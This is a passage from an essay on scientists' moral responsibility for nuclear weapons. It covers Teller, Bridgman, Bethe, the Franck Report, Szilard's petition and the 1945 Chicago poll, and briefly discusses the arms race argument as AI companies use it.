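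Teller did write that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work, and that he would quit if Szilard convinced him the moral objections were valid. Wellerstein's transcription has "keep working" where the Atomic Archive prints "quit working", but "quit" makes more sense after the sentence about duty. Teller even asked whether Szilard, Franck and the physicist Eugene Wigner thought it a crime to continue. He evidently believed that a scientist could refuse to build a weapon on moral grounds but should not tell the government what to do with it. That position is coherent, but it requires scientists to judge how others will use their work, because they could not otherwise know when to quit.

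### Teller's later campaigns

Within a few years of his 1945 letter, Teller was campaigning for the H-bomb, and in the 1980s he campaigned for Reagan's missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Yet in 1945 he had said that ending secrecy was the only cause he felt entitled to take up. He might have replied that his letter was about how to use a weapon and the later arguments were about whether to build one, but whether a country should build H-bombs is as political a question as whether it should drop them.

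Teller also could not claim to speak for physicists in general. Rogaway notes that some of his peers considered him irresponsible or even insane for taking these positions. Many physicists opposed missile defence, but many others supported it, and some thought a critical 1987 study by the American Physical Society was too negative or too political.

Teller continued to dislike secrecy, but his reasons changed. In 1945 he wanted the public to have the facts so that it could decide. Later, according to Wellerstein, he objected to secrecy because it slowed work on better bombs.

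Teller recognised that he had changed his mind, writing in his 2001 memoirs that he could not really agree with the man who had written the letter. He thought scientists should show what is possible, spread the knowledge as widely as they can, and share in the decisions "with everyone else in our democracy". This is the mild version of the view, and his campaigns for the H-bomb and missile defence are consistent with it.

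In his memoirs, however, Teller concluded that "Szilard was right" and that the scientists who made the bomb had a special responsibility. He thought Oppenheimer had also been right, because the scientists did not know enough about the political situation to have a valid opinion. In Teller's view, they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the technical details. This would have given the president another option while leaving the decision to him, and only the scientists could have done the work.

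### Percy Bridgman and the Manifesto

The most determined opponent of special duties for scientists was Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer and won the 1946 Nobel Prize for his work on very high pressures. Bridgman first made his case in a Boston talk, *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1946), and published it as an essay the following year. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) shows that he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under pressure for the Manhattan Project, and that this kind of work contributed to the design of the Nagasaki bomb. When he won the prize, a newspaper reported him as saying that his war work had been on steel for armour plating.

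In the essay, Bridgman separated causing something from being morally responsible for it. Physicists had helped to cause the bomb, but he asked whether they also had a moral obligation to make sure that society put their discoveries to good use. If they did, he argued, society would have a right to demand that they perform this duty and to punish them if they did not. Bridgman denied that society had any such right over individuals. Politicians could already control dangerous discoveries by deciding which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

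He also thought the duty would damage science. He wrote that understanding nature takes everything a person has, and that limits on the tools or subjects of research were therefore "unthinkable". In 1948, Time magazine quoted him as saying that if anybody should feel guilty about the bomb, it was God, who "put the facts there".

Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, gives the fullest reply, arguing that everyone has a general duty not to be reckless or negligent. Recklessness means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk, and negligence means failing to notice a risk one should have noticed. A person who burns brush in a dry summer without thinking about how to control the fire is responsible if it burns a neighbour's field. Some jobs reduce these duties. A defence lawyer, for example, need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other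 people the job of uncovering them. Science has no such arrangement, so if scientists ignore the consequences of their research, often nobody else is in a position to consider them.

Douglas also rejects the idea that gaining knowledge justifies any sacrifice, since nobody would hand over children for chemical tests, however much researchers might learn. In her view, scientists must either think about the consequences of their work themselves or let outsiders do it and lose much of their freedom to choose their research. Bridgman wanted scientists to avoid both the responsibility and the loss of freedom, but it is difficult to see how politicians could control dangerous discoveries through funding without limiting what scientists study.

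Jalloh defends a narrower version of Bridgman's claim, that social values may give someone a reason to take up or drop research but cannot help to show that a theory is true. Similarly, a chess player may do good by making a weak move to teach an opponent, but the move is still weak. This is a reasonable point about evidence, but it does not address Douglas's point about consequences. Someone measuring how plutonium behaves under pressure should not let politics affect the result, but can still ask what the measurement is for. Jalloh accepts that Bridgman's view leaves room for responsibility outside science.

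Bridgman could consistently sign the Russell-Einstein Manifesto in 1955 because he objected to duties that society imposed on scientists, not to those they took on voluntarily. He had often acted on his own political judgement. Holton (2005), in *Candor and Integrity in Science*, recalls that in 1939 Bridgman publicly closed his laboratory to visitors from totalitarian countries because their governments might make demands on their work. In March 1946 he wrote to Hans Bethe about the possibility that the coming bomb tests at Bikini would make the ocean itself explode. He was less concerned about the explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men", than that the public might later discover that scientists had not done everything they could to rule it out, and that the reaction might destroy scientific freedom.

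Bridgman's opinions about the bomb also fitted the Manifesto. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945) reports a talk he gave two months after Hiroshima. He said that responsibility for the weapon fell on the government and people who had called for it, not on the scientist. He also called for an international group to control the bomb, with inspectors in every country, and predicted the end of separate nations. The Manifesto likewise held governments mainly responsible and called for limits on national sovereignty. Its signatories spoke as human beings and did not tell scientists they had a special duty, so Bridgman could sign it without abandoning the position in his essay.

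Russell wanted famous scientists to sign because the public would listen to them, so Bridgman's signature counted for more than an ordinary citizen's. Bridgman could consistently choose to give this help while denying that scientists owed it to the public, but he could not say that his scientific standing was irrelevant. Two years later, in *Some of the Broader Implications of Science*, he still left the decision to people in general. Technology gives us more power, he said, and "it is up to us whether the use shall be beneficent or harmful".

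### Stanley Fish and the academic version

Stanley Fish, an American literary theorist and former dean, has made a similar case about university teachers and researchers in general. Rogaway quotes from his book *Save the World on Your Own Time*, which tells academics to do their own job and not somebody else's. Fish thinks that job is to interpret the world, reversing Marx's claim that the point is to change the world and not just to interpret it. As his title suggests, academics may still try to change the world outside working hours.

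Rogaway finds this attitude revolting, but thinks it may be harmless in literary theory, which nobody particularly expects to change the world. Scientists and engineers change the world whether or not they mean to, and he calls refusing to direct that change "morally bankrupt". He also considers it ungracious, because society subsidises academic research.

The first part of this reply is strong. An engineer who designs a surveillance system during the week and campaigns for privacy at the weekend has probably affected more people's privacy through the job than through the campaigning. Fish's division between the job and the citizen's own time does not fit a job like that. But Rogaway has not shown that scientists should be the ones to direct the change. His point about subsidies could support the other side, since taxpayers who fund research have a good claim to decide what it is for.

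### How well the premises hold up

A discovery has many uses, but this excuses less of the atomic scientists' work than it might seem to. When Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in 1938, almost everything about its use was still undecided. The designers at Los Alamos, by contrast, knew they were building a weapon. Much research falls between these cases, and there the difficulty of foreseeing uses may be a real excuse.

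The premise that technical skill gives nobody political authority still holds. Szilard did not dispute it, and his petition left the decision with Truman. But scientists may have duties because of what they know, even without authority. Jalloh gives the example of a drowning child whom only one person is close enough to save. That person has no special role as a rescuer. Everyone has a duty to save the child, but only this person can carry it out. Jalloh uses the example to argue against special duties for scientists, but it supports Szilard's argument, which requires only that people have an ordinary duty to object to a wrong and that few of them know about it.

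The argument from democratic authority works only under certain conditions. The public has to know that there is a decision to make, and in July 1945 it did not. The government has to answer to the public, so the argument is little help to a physicist working for a dictator. It is also weaker when a weapon harms people who cannot vote for the government that controls it, such as the Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout from the American Bravo test.

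Even where a democratic government answers to an informed public, the argument only rules out scientists overruling that government. They may still argue with it, as citizens of a democracy often do. The public also depends on scientists for much of what it needs to know. *Appendix M Extract from Report On Being a Scientist*, a guide to professional conduct from the National Academies Press, states that scientists have a responsibility to explain their work so that the public can make an informed decision about it. The guide adds that scientists sometimes keep such judgements for themselves because they think non-experts unqualified, and that science is "only one window on human experience".

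## The view that scientists should build first so that a worse power does not

Most of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project knew they were building a weapon, and they did it because they feared Germany would build one first. Hans Bethe, a refugee from Nazi Germany, at first turned the project down because he doubted it could succeed. He changed his mind in 1942, after seeing Fermi's stacks of graphite in Chicago, and joined despite his misgivings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist Recalls Scientists' Attitudes About the A-Bomb* quotes him recalling that the visit left him reasonably sure a bomb could be built, "but what a terrible thing to do".

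### The warnings of 1939 and 1940

In his letter to Roosevelt of 2 August 1939, reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Einstein asked the president to appoint somebody to keep in touch with the physicists, secure good uranium ore and help pay for experiments. He did not ask Roosevelt to build the bomb, though writers often describe the letter that way. He thought it "conceivable -- though much less certain" that a chain reaction in uranium would lead to extremely powerful bombs, and he imagined one arriving by boat and destroying a port.

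Einstein (1939) had only indirect evidence about Germany. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had seized, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, son of a senior German official, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium.

The full argument for building first came from two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, Otto Frisch, who had helped to confirm fission, and Rudolf Peierls. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. They argued that no shelter could protect many people from it, so the best reply to a German bomb would be a threat to use a similar one. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so a country that waited until Germany had the weapon would be too late.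 Britain should therefore start at once, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. They thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because wind would spread the radioactivity and kill large numbers of civilians.

Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information about a German project and that nobody in Germany might have had the idea. To find out, they suggested that Britain look for signs that Germany was exploiting the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia or buying uranium abroad, and that it trace Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

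Their estimate of a pound was far too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kilograms, roughly a hundred times as much, to sustain an explosive chain reaction. Separating enough for one bomb took the United States years. The mistake made a bomb look easier to build, for Germany as well as Britain, so the danger seemed closer than it was.

This is an argument for deterrence, and it depends on three conditions. There must be a serious chance that the rival is close to having the weapon. The weapon must be less dangerous in the hands of the scientists' own side than in the rival's. And the scientists must be able to stop if the rival drops out, or they will create a danger in response to one that no longer exists.

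### How close Germany came

Einstein was right to be suspicious, because the German army began a uranium project in 1939. But in 1942 Germany's leaders decided against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. Belfield (2022) writes in *Are you really in a race?* that armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons.

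The Allies confirmed this only much later. In 1943 the Manhattan Project set up Alsos, a mission of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe looking for German nuclear research. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In April 1945 the mission found the Germans' last experimental reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction, which Fermi's reactor had done in December 1942.

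The British then held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, did not believe the news at first. His early estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed were much too high, though he had a far better answer within about a week. Weizsäcker suggested that the German physicists had not wanted to succeed, but Otto Hahn said he did not believe that. Historians still argue about the physicists' motives, but the recordings leave little doubt that Germany was a long way from a bomb.

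The fear of a German bomb was therefore reasonable in 1940. By the end of 1942 it was out of date, though the Allies did not know that, and by the end of 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project had good evidence that the threat was gone.

### The project after Germany dropped out

Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that Los Alamos had never worked harder to speed things up than in the months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat had left by then. By his account, most of his colleagues stayed out of curiosity, to help end the war with Japan, or because they were content to let others decide how their work would be used.

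Oppenheimer gave a similar account of their motives in his farewell speech in November 1945. He said the fear that an enemy would get the bomb first had been strong early on but faded as victory became likely. Some people had joined out of curiosity or a sense of adventure. In the end, he said, they had done the work because scientists cannot stop themselves from finding out what is possible.

Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, but a new one. Japan never came close to building a bomb, so there was no Japanese bomb to deter. Anyone who wanted to use the bomb on Japan had to argue that it would save more lives than it took, and Frisch and Peierls's worry about civilians applied in full.

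Few people doubted that the bomb was less dangerous in American hands than it would have been in Nazi Germany's. But that did not mean the Americans would use it only as a deterrent, and three months after Germany surrendered they destroyed two Japanese cities with it. Meanwhile Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British group at Los Alamos, was passing secrets about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Scientists who build a weapon to keep it from one dangerous government may help another get it sooner.

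### Hans Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, supporters of the H-bomb made the same argument about the Soviet Union. The Berkeley physicist Luis Alvarez made it at the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. In testimony printed in Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE*, he said that his overpowering reason for building the H-bomb was the fear of waking up one day to pictures of such an explosion off the coast of Siberia. This time the rival was in fact working on the weapon, and had begun by 1949 at the latest.

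Bethe took longer to accept the argument. In October 1949 Teller asked him to return to Los Alamos full-time, and he decided not to. In the Nuclear Museum's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, he recalls that he told Oppenheimer's advisory committee the same month that the United States should not build the hydrogen bomb. After Truman decided to go ahead, Bethe opposed it publicly. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) quotes an April 1950 article in which he accepted that it might be better to die than to lose one's liberty, but thought that a war fought with H-bombs would destroy liberty too.

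That summer he joined the work after all. He explained his reason in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. He hoped to prove that nobody could make an H-bomb, which he thought would give the United States the greatest security it could have. The hope was plausible. In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found that Teller's design would need an extraordinary amount of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, and further calculations by Ulam and Fermi revealed more problems.

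Then in the spring of 1951 Teller and Ulam came up with a design that looked almost certain to work. Bethe assumed that Soviet physicists could think of it too, and now wanted the United States to have the weapon "first and as soon as possible". He spent more than a year at Los Alamos between 1951 and 1953 leading theoretical work on it.

Bethe still thought the H-bomb a calamity. In *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1982), which he wrote in 1954 and the government kept secret for decades, he called the possibility of a Soviet H-bomb "the only valid argument" for an American one. He wrote that the American position would still have been tenable if the United States had lost the race and only the Soviet Union had the weapon. He thought the best outcome would have been for neither country to build it.

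Bethe thought the United States should have proposed an agreement to that effect. Nobody could rely on such a complicated weapon without testing it, and other countries would immediately detect a test, so neither side would need inspectors to catch cheating. Garwin and Gottfried doubt that this could have worked, because the memoirs of the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later showed that his government would never have considered it. Bethe himself had thought a refusal likely, but he wanted to make the offer anyway because a refusal would have persuaded more American scientists that the work was necessary.

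After the country had decided to build the bomb and had a sound design, he followed a different rule, that anyone already in a race "clearly must endeavor to win it". He added that "one can try to forestall the race itself". The claim that one must try to win is the weakest step in his reasoning, because if coming second was tolerable, a scientist who thought the weapon was a calamity did not have to help his country come first.

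Bethe had other reasons, according to Adam Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Bethe, Hans*. He thought that someone else would do the work if he didn't, and that people who worked on weapons earned "the right to be heard" about what to do with them. He was heard, and later advised presidents on a test ban. But earning the right to be heard would be a reason to work on almost any weapon, whether or not a rival was building one. Bethe sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist", and in 1983 he said that the H-bomb had been unnecessary and should never have been built.

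Bethe also came to suspect that America's H-bomb had helped the Soviet Union to make its own. In the 1982 interview he favoured a British weapons scientist's theory that Soviet scientists had worked out the design from the fallout of the American Mike test in 1952, as the British later did from a Soviet test. Soviet weapons scientists have denied this. It is harder to dispute Bethe's more modest point that Soviet scientists learned from the test that an H-bomb was possible, which he had been unsure of in 1950.

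### "Technically sweet"

Oppenheimer's committee opposed a crash programme for the H-bomb in 1949 but supported a new design in 1951. At the 1954 hearing, he explained the change by saying that people who come across something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded, as had happened with the atomic bomb. He said he could not imagine the 1949 report having the same tone if the committee's members had known about the later design.

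Oppenheimer was describing how he and his colleagues had behaved, not giving advice, and in the same testimony he said the world would probably be somewhat safer if both sides could have avoided the H-bomb. Even so, his remark counts against the view that fear of the Soviet Union drove the scientists' decisions. The Soviet Union was a rival in both 1949 and 1951, and the main change between those years was the design. Bethe's defence was that a good design made a Soviet H-bomb more likely. That is a fair reply, but it also suited people who wanted to see whether the design would work.

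Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, applied Oppenheimer's remark to his own field. *THE DOOMSDAY INVENTION* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a meeting at which the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Hinton why he did the research if he expected people to misuse it. Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

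According to McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton had stopped quoting Oppenheimer by May 2023, when he left Google and began warning about AI. Fortune (2023) reported that he now consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The atomic scientists' argument differs from both explanations because it depends on a worse rival. Curiosity, the motive in the Oppenheimer quotation, requires no rival, and the excuse works just as well if the other person would have been more careful.

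### The argument in AI companies

The founders of leading AI companies have argued much more directly that they should build first. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December they and others founded OpenAI. Their announcement said that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

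Unlike the Manhattan Project, OpenAI promised, in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with another project and help it if that project cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. In early 2026 it dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures fell behind. Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, an essay critical of the change, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who doubted that it made sense "to make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

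AI companies have better evidence of a race than the atomic scientists did, because their competitors sell products that anyone can test. It is harder to show that the competitors are worse. Altman wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to create an alternative to OpenAI. Each new company had reasons to trust itself more than the others, but also gave them another competitor to worry about. With so many companies, it is also unclear what would count as the rival dropping out of the race.

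### Belfield's warning and the best reply

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, draws the opposite lesson from Szilard's story. He argues that the United States built the bomb so quickly only because scientists called for it and volunteered to do the work. In its peak year the project took 0.4% of the country's economic output, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. Without the wartime project, he thinks, nuclear weapons might have arrived a decade or so later. He speculates that international control would then have had a better chance, because Stalin died in 1953.

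His other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the late 1950s. Ellsberg and his colleagues believed secret forecasts that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles and might be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, while the United States had about forty.

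Belfield concludes that people should be highly confident that a rival is racing before they call for a race themselves. They should also be wary of secrecy, which can hide a mistake from people who might correct it. He worries that people who care about AI safety will one day support an American crash programme to build AGI because they wrongly believe that China has one.

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the charity Founders Pledge, gave the best answer. Ruhl thought Belfield was judging the scientists with hindsight. They did not know what Germany was doing, and a murderous dictatorship might have become the only country with nuclear weapons. Given this uncertainty, they had to weigh how bad each outcome would be, and Ruhl thought they chose correctly. Belfield largely agreed, having already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they knew at the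 time.

Frisch and Peierls's point about timing strengthens Ruhl's reply. Belfield's rule would have been bad advice in 1940, because if a bomb takes years to build, a country that waits until it is highly confident about its rival may wait too long.

Another reader objected that Belfield had focused on cases in which people overestimated a rival. Governments have also underestimated rivals, as when American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common. He and Ruhl later wrote the article *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), which urges governments to examine such claims calmly before acting on them.

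Belfield's case is much stronger for the later years. He pointed out to Ruhl that accurate information arrived about Germany in 1944 and about Soviet missiles in 1961, but neither build-up stopped. Frisch and Peierls had listed what to look for in Germany in 1940, but the Manhattan Project did not set up the Alsos mission until 1943. When the mission found no German bomb, the project's leaders did not treat that as a reason to stop.

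## The view that scientists must warn the public and advise governments

Some of the scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone tried to influence what governments did with the bomb. They thought people who understand a danger before everyone else have a duty to tell somebody who can act on it. Presidents and voters cannot take account of a weapon they have never heard of, and speaking up usually does a scientist far less harm than silence might do to everyone else.

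The duty to warn and advise comes from knowing about a danger, so it also applies to scientists who had no part in creating it. It leaves the decision with governments and voters, and is therefore compatible with the mild version of the view that scientists have no special say. It also does not require scientists to resign. A scientist who stays keeps learning about the technology, and officials may listen more readily to an insider than to someone who has left.

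John Mark Hansen, writing in The Atlantic, calls Einstein's 1939 letter "the nuclear age's first great act of scientific responsibility". The letter is an awkward example, because its warning about a German bomb helped to start work on an American one. Scientists who tell a government about a dangerous technology may also give it the idea of building that technology. By 1944 work on the bomb was already under way, and the scientists who gave warnings were asking their governments for restraint.

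### Bohr's approaches to Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and joined the British scientists working with the Manhattan Project. He soon became less interested in the bomb's design than in what would happen after the war. He argued that the United States and Britain could not keep the bomb to themselves for long, and that any temporary advantage might matter less than the permanent danger of an arms race. He wanted them to tell the Soviet Union that the project existed before the bomb was ready, without revealing how to make one. He thought they would give up little by doing this, and that it might create enough trust for a later agreement on control. If Stalin learned about the bomb only when it exploded, Bohr believed, he would assume that his allies meant to use it against him.

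Bohr first took the idea to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew Roosevelt. Frankfurter came back with the impression that the president was also worried and would welcome suggestions from Churchill. Bohr met Churchill in London on 16 May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Churchill spent much of it arguing with his own scientific adviser, and when Bohr asked whether he might write to him, Churchill said he hoped the letter would not be about politics.

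Roosevelt was friendlier. He read a memorandum that Bohr had written in July, talked with him for more than an hour on 26 August, and seemed to agree. But when Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park in September, they signed a note rejecting the idea of telling the world about the bomb. They also called for inquiries to make sure that Bohr was not leaking information, particularly to the Russians. A Soviet physicist had invited Bohr to Moscow that spring. Bohr had shown the letter to British intelligence before answering it, but Churchill still distrusted him.

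Bohr was right that the monopoly would be short. Nobody can say whether Stalin would have responded to an offer, but secrecy achieved less than Churchill believed, because Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project. Bohr's approach depended on persuading Roosevelt and Churchill in private, and when they turned him down he had nobody else to ask without breaking the law. He did not publish his memorandum until 1950, in an open letter to the United Nations, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

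### The Franck Report

On 2 June 1945 Arthur Compton told the staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory what the government's Interim Committee had been discussing. His briefing prompted them to act, according to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*. James Franck chaired a committee of seven that included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted its report. The committee finished the report on 11 June, five weeks before the first atomic bomb test.

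*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) considered several ways the United States might stay safe without an international agreement. The country could keep its discoveries secret, but physicists everywhere knew the basic facts about fission, and Soviet scientists had understood their implications in 1940. It could try to buy up the world's uranium, but the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits of its own.

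The United States could also build more and better bombs than anyone else. The committee thought this would not prevent a surprise attack, since a country afraid of being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. With ten tons of atomic explosive, an attacker could destroy the industry and most of the population across at least 500 square miles. The only defence left would be to scatter America's factories and city-dwellers around the country, which the committee admitted would be enormously difficult.

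The committee predicted that without an agreement the arms race would be on in earnest "not later than the morning after" the United States first revealed the weapon. It thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead and eight or ten to draw even. The first estimate was very good, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima, though Klaus Fuchs's spying had helped it. If drawing even meant having as many weapons, the second estimate was too short, because in 1955 the United States still had many times as many as the Soviet Union.

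How the world first learned about the bomb therefore mattered a great deal. If the United States dropped it on Japan without warning, other countries would find it hard to believe that the Americans wanted to abolish such weapons. Franck and colleagues suggested exploding one in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of all the United Nations. The United States could then tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." If Japan still fought on, the United States might use the bomb if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after telling Japan to surrender or evacuate a certain area.

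Later accounts often leave out that the committee proposed this demonstration only on the assumption that international control was possible. If it was not, the committee thought the United States should delay the arms race for as long as it could. It believed that even a harmless demonstration would start the race, and that other countries would join more slowly if they had to guess whether an atomic bomb worked. It therefore recommended that the United States keep the weapon hidden for several years while building up a stockpile. This second recommendation is about national advantage and is hard to square with the first.

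Franck took the report to Washington, where Compton forwarded it with a critical note. He objected that the committee had not mentioned that the war might last longer and cost more lives without military use of the bomb. This was not quite fair, because the committee did mention saving American lives but thought the loss of trust abroad might outweigh it. Compton also doubted that anything less than military use would convince the world to make sacrifices for lasting peace. The scientific panel, which included Compton, then advised military use. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and his advisers found the committee's recommendations unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011).

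### Szilard's petition

Szilard had already tried to reach the president. In May he and two colleagues had taken their concerns to James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, but failed to persuade him. In July he turned to a petition, explaining in his covering letter that it would at least put the scientists' objections on record.

Szilard wrote two main versions of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). The first, dated 3 July, is much angrier in tone. In it, he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and added that American aircraft were already attacking Japanese cities with methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them on England. He asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Metallurgical Laboratory signed this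 version, but Szilard never submitted it and instead rewrote it to win more support.

The final version of Szilard's (1945) *A Petition to the President of the United States* dropped the comparison with Germany and the description of the bomb as a means of annihilating cities. Szilard had earlier asked Truman simply to rule out using the bomb. He now asked that the United States not use it unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, Truman was to decide in light of his moral responsibilities. Szilard also added an argument from national interest, similar to the Franck Report's. He argued that America's lead gave it an "obligation of restraint", and that violating this obligation would make it harder for the country to bring the bomb under control later.

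Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the version of 17 July. They ranged from Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, to research assistants and a technician, and many were biologists and chemists. Softening the text had gained Szilard only eleven signatures overall. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, including Franck himself, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a doctor, signed.

Szilard gave the petition to Compton to send through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, received it on 25 July, the day the army issued the order to drop the bombs. He kept it until 1 August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an official filed it. Truman was away at the Potsdam conference and almost certainly never saw it.

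Szilard's petition might have made little difference even if Truman had read it. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published terms for Japan's surrender, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. Truman could have argued that he had met the petition's main condition. Szilard might have replied that the terms were not detailed, since they did not say whether the emperor could keep his throne. But Szilard had made compromises to attract signatures, and these made the final version much easier to satisfy than the first.

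Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later government lists that sorted its signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the date a signer left the project. He concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate against the signers. This is plausible, but many scientists left the project after the war anyway, so the departure dates alone do not show that anyone lost a job for signing.

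### The poll of 12 July 1945

While Szilard was collecting signatures, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory day to day, to find out what its scientists thought. On 12 July Daniels polled 150 of them, asking which of five procedures came closest to their own view of how any new weapons should be used in the war against Japan.

| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
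| Use the weapons in whatever way would be militarily most effective in making Japan surrender quickly with the fewest American casualties | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
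| Make no military use of the weapons, but demonstrate them publicly in an experiment | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapons as secret as possible and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

The second answer was ambiguous. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean a bomb on an isolated naval base or a bomb on a city, with the rest of the arsenal held back. Compton told the army that this answer matched his own preference, although he had just advised direct military use. A defender of the bombing could correctly add the first two answers and report that 61% of the scientists accepted military use in Japan, while an opponent could correctly add the second, third and fourth and report that 83% wanted some kind of demonstration.

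Few of the scientists polled took either extreme position. Of the respondents, 15% chose military effectiveness with no demonstration, and 13% ruled out military use in that war. The poll does not show what people thought at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge, and the respondents knew little about Japan's government or the plans for an invasion. Daniels also did not ask about publishing the surrender terms, so the poll cannot be used to estimate how many people supported the petition.

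### The *Bulletin* and the scientists' federation

The scientists could warn only people who already knew about the bomb until August 1945, when the bombing of Hiroshima made it possible to address the public. Staff of the Metallurgical Laboratory formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, and in December 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist Hyman Goldsmith began publishing the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Similar groups formed at the project's other sites, and in November 1945 they joined together as the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists.

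The federation's first campaign was about who should run atomic energy in the United States. The War Department supported the May-Johnson bill, which many of the younger scientists thought would leave the army in control and punish researchers harshly for breaches of secrecy. The federation's members went to Washington, briefed congressmen and reporters, and supported Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill to create a civilian commission. The scientists were divided on this too. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence at first endorsed the May-Johnson bill.

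The Franck Report became part of this campaign. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how, in January 1946, Rabinowitch asked the army to declassify it. An officer who passed on the request guessed that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell. The army agreed but demanded changes, and the *Bulletin* printed a censored text that May.

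Some of the cuts concerned technical matters, such as the use of thorium, but others had nothing to do with technical secrets. The censors removed a sentence saying that bombing Japan without warning could destroy the chances of an international agreement. They blacked out another line so thoroughly that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. In that line, the scientists feared that an early, unannounced use of the bomb might make other countries see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent". The public first read the warning nine months after Hiroshima, without some of its most pointed criticisms of the government.

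The *Bulletin* is now best known for the Doomsday Clock, which shows how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew it for the cover of the June 1947 issue and set it at seven minutes to midnight. Her husband Alexander, a physicist, had signed Szilard's petition. The clock stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. The experts set it without a formula, by discussing the state of the world, including its politics, and agreeing on a time.

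### Cryptographers against backdoors

Cryptographers have used the same methods since the Snowden disclosures. In January 2014 more than fifty American researchers published an open letter condemning mass surveillance, the secret weakening of internet security standards, and government pressure on companies to install backdoors, which are deliberate ways around a system's security. They argued that criminals and foreign governments could exploit the same weaknesses. They accepted that the authorities needed ways to pursue terrorists and criminals, but asked the government to open its mass surveillance to public scrutiny and stop undermining security technology.

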